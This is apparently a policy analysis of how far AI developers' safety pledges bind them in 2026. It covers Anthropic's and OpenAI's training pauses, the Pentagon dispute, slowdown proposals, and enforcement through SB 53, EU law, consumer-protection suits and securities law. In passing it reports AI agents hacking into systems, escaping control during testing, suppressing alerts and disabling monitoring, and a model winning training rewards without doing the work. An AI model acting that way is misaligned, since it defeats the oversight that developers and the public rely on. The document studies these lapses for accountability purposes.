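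Anthropic didn't claim that its Responsible Scaling Policy had required either pause, and by then it had dropped that policy's unconditional promise to stop. Axios noted that two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The statements are compatible, because a company can pause some training environments without stopping work on a model. But they show that a company's decision to pause can have little to do with its formal risk policy.

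An outside event seems to have mattered more. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and agrees that the disclosure prompted the search. It also conceded in a later assessment that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", so it could not have relied on them to trigger a pause.

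Several earlier decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's habits, because it made them before any public pressure over the break-ins. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the work. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and halted most new product features. By Anthropic's account, this reassignment began in the spring and most teams had finished by early summer, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as new in August.

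These steps also served Anthropic's interests. A model that cheats at its training tasks is less useful, and the company could lose its most valuable property if its security is weak. All the details come from Anthropic, which published them when it needed to show that it took the problem seriously.

Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed a safety lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons were off for 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Those filters were part of the protections Anthropic deserved credit for when it released Claude Opus 4. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably smaller than the number suggests, but the lapse lasted eleven months.

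The same report mentioned an internal model, known as Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. Unless the reason is known, this should not be counted as a refusal on safety grounds, because developers also withhold models when they are expensive to run or when a better one is nearly ready.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift the two limits, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the military itself.

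The limits were specific and predated the dispute, and the other side stated the penalty before Anthropic made its final decision. Few safety pledges have been tested so clearly. Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by amending its terms, as it amended its promise to pause that same week, but it chose to accept it.

One explanation for the difference is that a limit on use doesn't slow research. Anthropic could turn away a customer and keep building its next model, whereas a unilateral pause would have let its rivals overtake it. The refusal may also have pleased employees and customers who cared about surveillance. So even if the refusal was sincere, it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would halt a dangerous model.

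Anthropic kept some federal business despite the Pentagon's blacklist. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* refers to Anthropic expanding an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government. Anthropic also challenged the designation in court. A ruling would decide whether the government may impose such a penalty, but either way, Anthropic held to its terms when it had every reason to expect one.

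### Offers to slow down together

By late August many people at the leading developers were asking for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination. The company said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing development as soon as possible. Legality is a concern because competitors that agree to limit what they produce can violate competition law.

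On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

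Anthropic chose to admit evaluators, the step it could most easily take alone. Doing so doesn't require it to slow down, so a rival gains nothing by refusing to follow. Admitting evaluators could also make the later steps possible by reducing the secrecy that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The promise leaves out most of what would make it binding. An evaluator needs access to unreleased models and internal records, freedom to publish bad news, and some assurance that the company won't end the arrangement after an unfavourable report. Outsiders now usually learn about a pause when the company announces it, so an evaluator with all of these would be a real improvement. It could report what the company did, but it might still have no power to stop a training run.

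METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI gives some idea of what to expect. The reviewers found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, and the public learned of them, but the review ended before they could confirm the repairs. METR's November review of Anthropic covered only one section of a risk report. Neither review placed a permanent evaluator inside the company, so there is still little evidence of whether the two developers will keep their matching promises.

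The second and third steps depend on what others do. This makes them easier to keep than a promise to slow down alone, as the two-developer game illustrates, but it also means that Anthropic gives up nothing until its rivals agree. A company that expects to lose without self-improving AI, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, can sincerely want a collective slowdown and still race until one begins.

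Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which went further than the September proposal required. But Anthropic set the length itself, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time it would have needed for other work.

### Why the companies held back

The table compares the main episodes. In every case involving training or a release, the developer decided when it was safe to continue.

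| Episode | Trigger | Did an earlier pledge require it? | Outside check | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Break-ins by its models | Only a general promise to slow down if necessary | METR reviewed the break-in | After two weeks, or on 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Test results | Yes, though perhaps a fuller halt | OpenAI promised outside testing | Release on 3 September, with some limits remaining |
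| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | Only the general promise | Repairs judged by OpenAI | 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | Unclear | None reported | Replaced on 17 November |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training | Break-ins by its models | No specific pledge cited | METR review planned | Mostly over by 31 August |
| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon | A government demand | Yes, its existing terms | The government itself | No fixed end |

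Incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than pledges do. If pledges were the main cause, pauses would tend to start when a model crossed a threshold the company had set in advance. That happened with Astra, but the training pauses at both companies began after something went wrong. Those pauses concerned the models' behavior and containment, which capability thresholds don't measure.

The pledges still had some use. The Critical level in OpenAI's framework gave the company a term for what it had found in Astra and a reason to tell the public within a day. Without that level, OpenAI might have tightened security quietly and released the model on schedule. The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI disclosed and which safeguards it built more than how long it waited.

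Incidents also threatened the companies directly. The July agents had compromised OpenAI's own research systems, so even a purely self-interested developer would have wanted to stop and fix the problem. Responsible Care similarly had better results on accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, than on pollution, which mostly hurt others. A model that endangered only people outside the company would be a harder test of a developer's safety pledges.

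Fear of being sued may have contributed to the pauses. After July, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Any of them could sue, and a prompt pause would help OpenAI show that it hadn't just carried on. The companies' lawyers presumably saw this, but neither company has mentioned liability as a reason, and fear of lawsuits wouldn't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had harmed any customer.

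The evidence for pressure from employees is thinner. The letter shows that many people at Anthropic wanted a coordinated slowdown, including some of the leaders who would have to order one. But signing it is much milder than threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A company might also pause before anyone makes a threat, and outsiders would then see no sign of the pressure.

Concern for reputation before an IPO doesn't fit the pattern especially well. In the summer and autumn, Anthropic was about to list its shares while OpenAI was putting off its own listing until 2027, yet both paused training within weeks of each other. A coming IPO also gives a company reasons both to pause and to keep going, since investors dislike scandals and delays. Anthropic's IPO may have had more influence on when the restraint ended. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares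 began trading, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted how close the dates were. OpenAI also advertised that its model had beaten Anthropic's best at multistep professional work for a fraction of the cost. The timing could be a coincidence, but OpenAI would certainly have known about the listing when it chose a launch date.

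## Laws and outside checks that could enforce the pledges

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, each decided for itself when it was safe to start again. A pledge is easier to believe if someone outside the company can penalize it for breaking the pledge. State attorneys general, European officials, federal regulators, investors and shareholders all have some power to do this, but each can punish only certain kinds of broken pledge.

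### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the risks of using its own models internally. The company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

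A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a breach that lasted 100 days might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 100 violations, with a maximum of $100 million. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the Los Angeles Times. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes and $100 million in a little over a day.

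Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protections for contractors who report wrongdoing. An August 2025 draft, outlined by Stanford Law School (2025), also included independent audits, which the final law does not require.

Employees may therefore be the state's best source of evidence. SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting violations to the attorney general. This makes exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024 much riskier for a company. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who noticed a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

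### Following the text or changing it

A company must follow its current framework, but it can rewrite it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but nobody outside the company has to approve either.

Suppose a company's framework requires a particular safeguard for any model able to attack a power grid, and the safeguard isn't ready. Launching such a model anyway would violate SB 53, but the company would probably comply if it deleted the requirement on Monday, launched on Tuesday, and published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Customers could learn about the weaker rule four weeks after they started using the model. Anthropic loosened its standard of protection against insiders eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. Had SB 53 been in force and applied to that policy, Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after the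 launch to publish the change.

SB 53 thus penalises developers for breaking a promise but does little to discourage them from withdrawing one. It does make withdrawals public, and a similar rule would have helped with the corporate climate targets that disappeared without explanation.

Companies also have some choice about which promises become binding. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher explains that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises stay in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

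SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic's RSP. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which fits the RSP. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages those risks, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic secretly ignored the RSP, an attorney general could argue that it had violated its framework or made false or misleading statements about its risk management. Neither argument would help much if Anthropic announced a change to the RSP.

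### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It stood by its narrower reading of the framework, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in indirect tests that it could work alone for long periods, and that its internal experts agreed that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

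Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework can owe a penalty even if it sincerely misread the framework. The law's good-faith exception covers only false statements, which must also have been reasonable. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's wording required, but it might set a low penalty for an honest mistake.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding was public by mid-November. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one ambiguous passage before the launch.

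### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, a check that California's legislators removed.

These state laws could be short-lived. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks. A developer that expects Congress to follow that recommendation has less reason to fear a penalty that a state might take years to win.

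The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual turnover were twice its first-half revenue, 3% would be nearly $1 billion. The Commission can also demand information from developers, evaluate their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

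Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2025) told California in August 2025 that it was the first American AI company to announce it would sign, and asked the state not to duplicate the code's requirements. Rewriting a framework does less to free a developer from its obligations in Europe, because the Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use them.

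### Misleading the public

Federal law also bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

Deception is easier to prove when a company misstates what it does now than when it breaks a promise about the future. The claim "We monitor every test" is false if nobody is watching. A promise such as "We will pause if a model is too dangerous" is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to pause, or if it keeps advertising the promise after abandoning it. A company that made the promise sincerely and later withdrew it in public probably has not deceived anyone in the legal sense, even if people relied on the promise for years.

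A first offence often brings little or no fine. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of deceiving users about privacy. The next year it accused Google of another privacy violation, one that broke the order settling the first case, which allowed the FTC to seek a fine. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing and paid $22.5 million in the second, a record at the time. An AI developer could expect its first broken promise to lead to an order, with fines if it then disobeyed.

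State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, 15 of them warned OpenAI in an August letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it could do so safely. Florida's attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

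California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

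These older laws offer broader remedies. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, but the other remedies could cost OpenAI far more.

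California's unfair competition claim is a better test of whether OpenAI's assurances bind it than the public nuisance claim, because OpenAI's assurances about monitoring are a central part of the unfair competition case. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, so California could win on that ground even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This complaint about fairness is reasonable, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models hacked into systems without permission, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing. In September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said that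 his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

### Misleading investors

Under securities law, people who buy shares can sue for their losses if the prospectus contains a materially false statement or misleads by leaving out a fact. Careful wording greatly reduces the company's risk of such a lawsuit.

A company can break a safety pledge at much less legal risk if its prospectus says the pledge may change, even if the pledge sounds almost as good in an interview as a firm one. Suppose two companies go public. One writes in its prospectus that it will delay any model that fails its safety tests, while the other writes that it currently intends to do so but may change its policy at any time. If both later release a model that failed, investors in the first company can argue that it misled them. Investors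 in the second would have a harder time arguing this because the prospectus warned them that it might happen.

Anthropic's prospectus resembles the second company's. It states, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," and reportedly describes the founders' donation pledges as voluntary and revocable. These warnings are honest and useful to investors, but they also give investors written notice not to rely on the promises that the public admires.

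A company that warns investors of a possible danger can still mislead them if it knows the danger has already materialised. This may help explain why Anthropic amended its prospectus nine days before its shares began trading, to disclose that it had met its threshold for AI research. The company hasn't said it feared a lawsuit, but its lawyers would have had good reason to insist on the change.

Investors also cannot recover anything unless they lose money. If a company breaks a safety pledge and its share price rises 5%, its shareholders have no claim, though they may have one if the model later causes a disaster and the price falls 30%. Securities law is therefore better at discouraging a company from hiding a risk than from taking one. It would not compensate most of the people a dangerous model might hurt, because they own no shares.

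### Suing a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to the public purpose. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Going public has made Anthropic far easier to sue, because shareholders now need to hold only $2 million of its shares rather than 2% of the company. At the IPO price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% would have cost about $28 billion. A wealthy campaigner, or a few hundred employees acting together, could meet the lower threshold. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, worth about $10 billion at the valuation used in its 2025 restructuring.

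Shareholders who can sue may still struggle to win. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. A board that read the test results, discussed them for an afternoon and then released the model would probably meet this standard. People harmed by a release can't bring this kind of suit unless they own enough shares.

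OpenAI has an additional overseer, the California Attorney General, because its non-profit parent holds charitable assets. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the state had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". About a year later he sued both the non-profit and the business, but over their conduct towards the public rather than those concessions.

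### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

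An external auditor would be an improvement if it could publish its findings and the company couldn't replace it with a more agreeable one. But the accord is nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out, so a company that neglected it would risk only harming its reputation and displeasing the president.

Displeasing the president can be expensive for a developer, as Anthropic found when the government designated it a supply-chain risk. But the government was punishing Anthropic for keeping to its terms. It may be slow to punish a developer for insufficient caution, because Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

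Seven weeks after the signing, California sued one of the signatories under existing laws. The accord had no reported role in the case. An attorney general can subpoena OpenAI's records, but nobody can use the accord to compel a company to hand over anything.

### What an outsider can check

Regulators and auditors can enforce a promise only if they can find out whether the company kept it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims, which are specific enough to be false and can be checked against evidence. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to meet this standard, but "We gave this team 20% of our computing power" could meet it if the company kept detailed accounts of its computing and let somebody inspect them.

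Brundage and colleagues proposed three kinds of ways to check developers' claims. Institutions can supply independent audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of incidents. Software can keep an audit trail of how developers built and tested a system. Secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power can provide evidence that is harder to fake. Detailed records of computing power might have settled the dispute over the Superalignment team's share of it.

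Of these, independent testing is the most advanced. Outsiders can question a finished model, try to get round its safeguards and compare their results with the developer's. They can also review a developer's risk report, as METR did for one section of Anthropic's. They have more trouble checking what happens inside a company between releases, such as whether it keeps its monitoring on or has fixed a weakness that reviewers found.

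Even the monitoring records may be incomplete. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who relied on those records could honestly report that nothing had gone wrong. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

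Legal powers don't guarantee access either. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. California did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than the company had disclosed publicly.

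SB 53 would probably not have revealed most of those cases. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's computers and injures nobody may meet neither definition, so the state could miss the kind of warning that came before the attack on Hugging Face.

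### Does enforcement make promises vaguer?

A company that has to obey its own rules has a reason to write rules too vague to break. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53 because OpenAI's framework tied specific safeguards to a specific level of risk. Anthropic's compliance document ties no specific safeguards to risk levels, so critics have much less to test. The law may have exposed OpenAI to more trouble because its legal commitments were more specific.

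Some arithmetic suggests that fines aren't yet the main cause. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will want to break a specific promise, and a 50% chance that it will pay a penalty if it does. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise carries an expected cost of at most

0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000

A frontier developer might spend more than that on one engineer, and it would accept the cost if a clear promise helped it recruit or win customers. Its wish to stay flexible and its fear of being publicly found to have broken the law therefore probably matter more than the fine. If the penalty were $1 billion, the expected cost would be $100 million, and the developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to delete the promise. Raising the fines without also requiring better rules could thus make the frameworks worse.

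The chemical industry's experience suggests that independent audits alone don't solve this problem. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow.

Dean Ball, an AI policy commentator, defends SB 53's flexibility. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Anthropic abandoned its three-month testing schedule, which supports his argument because the schedule would have been harder to correct if it had been set by law instead of company policy.

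Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't think the companies should either. In American accounting, a private body of experts writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Developers might choose the most lenient regulator unless the government revoked its licence.

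A more modest law could let each company set its own thresholds but require it to specify, for each one, a safeguard, a deadline and a consequence for missing the deadline. The law could also require a notice period before a company loosens its framework. A company could still set its thresholds too high, but it would have to commit to specific safeguards.
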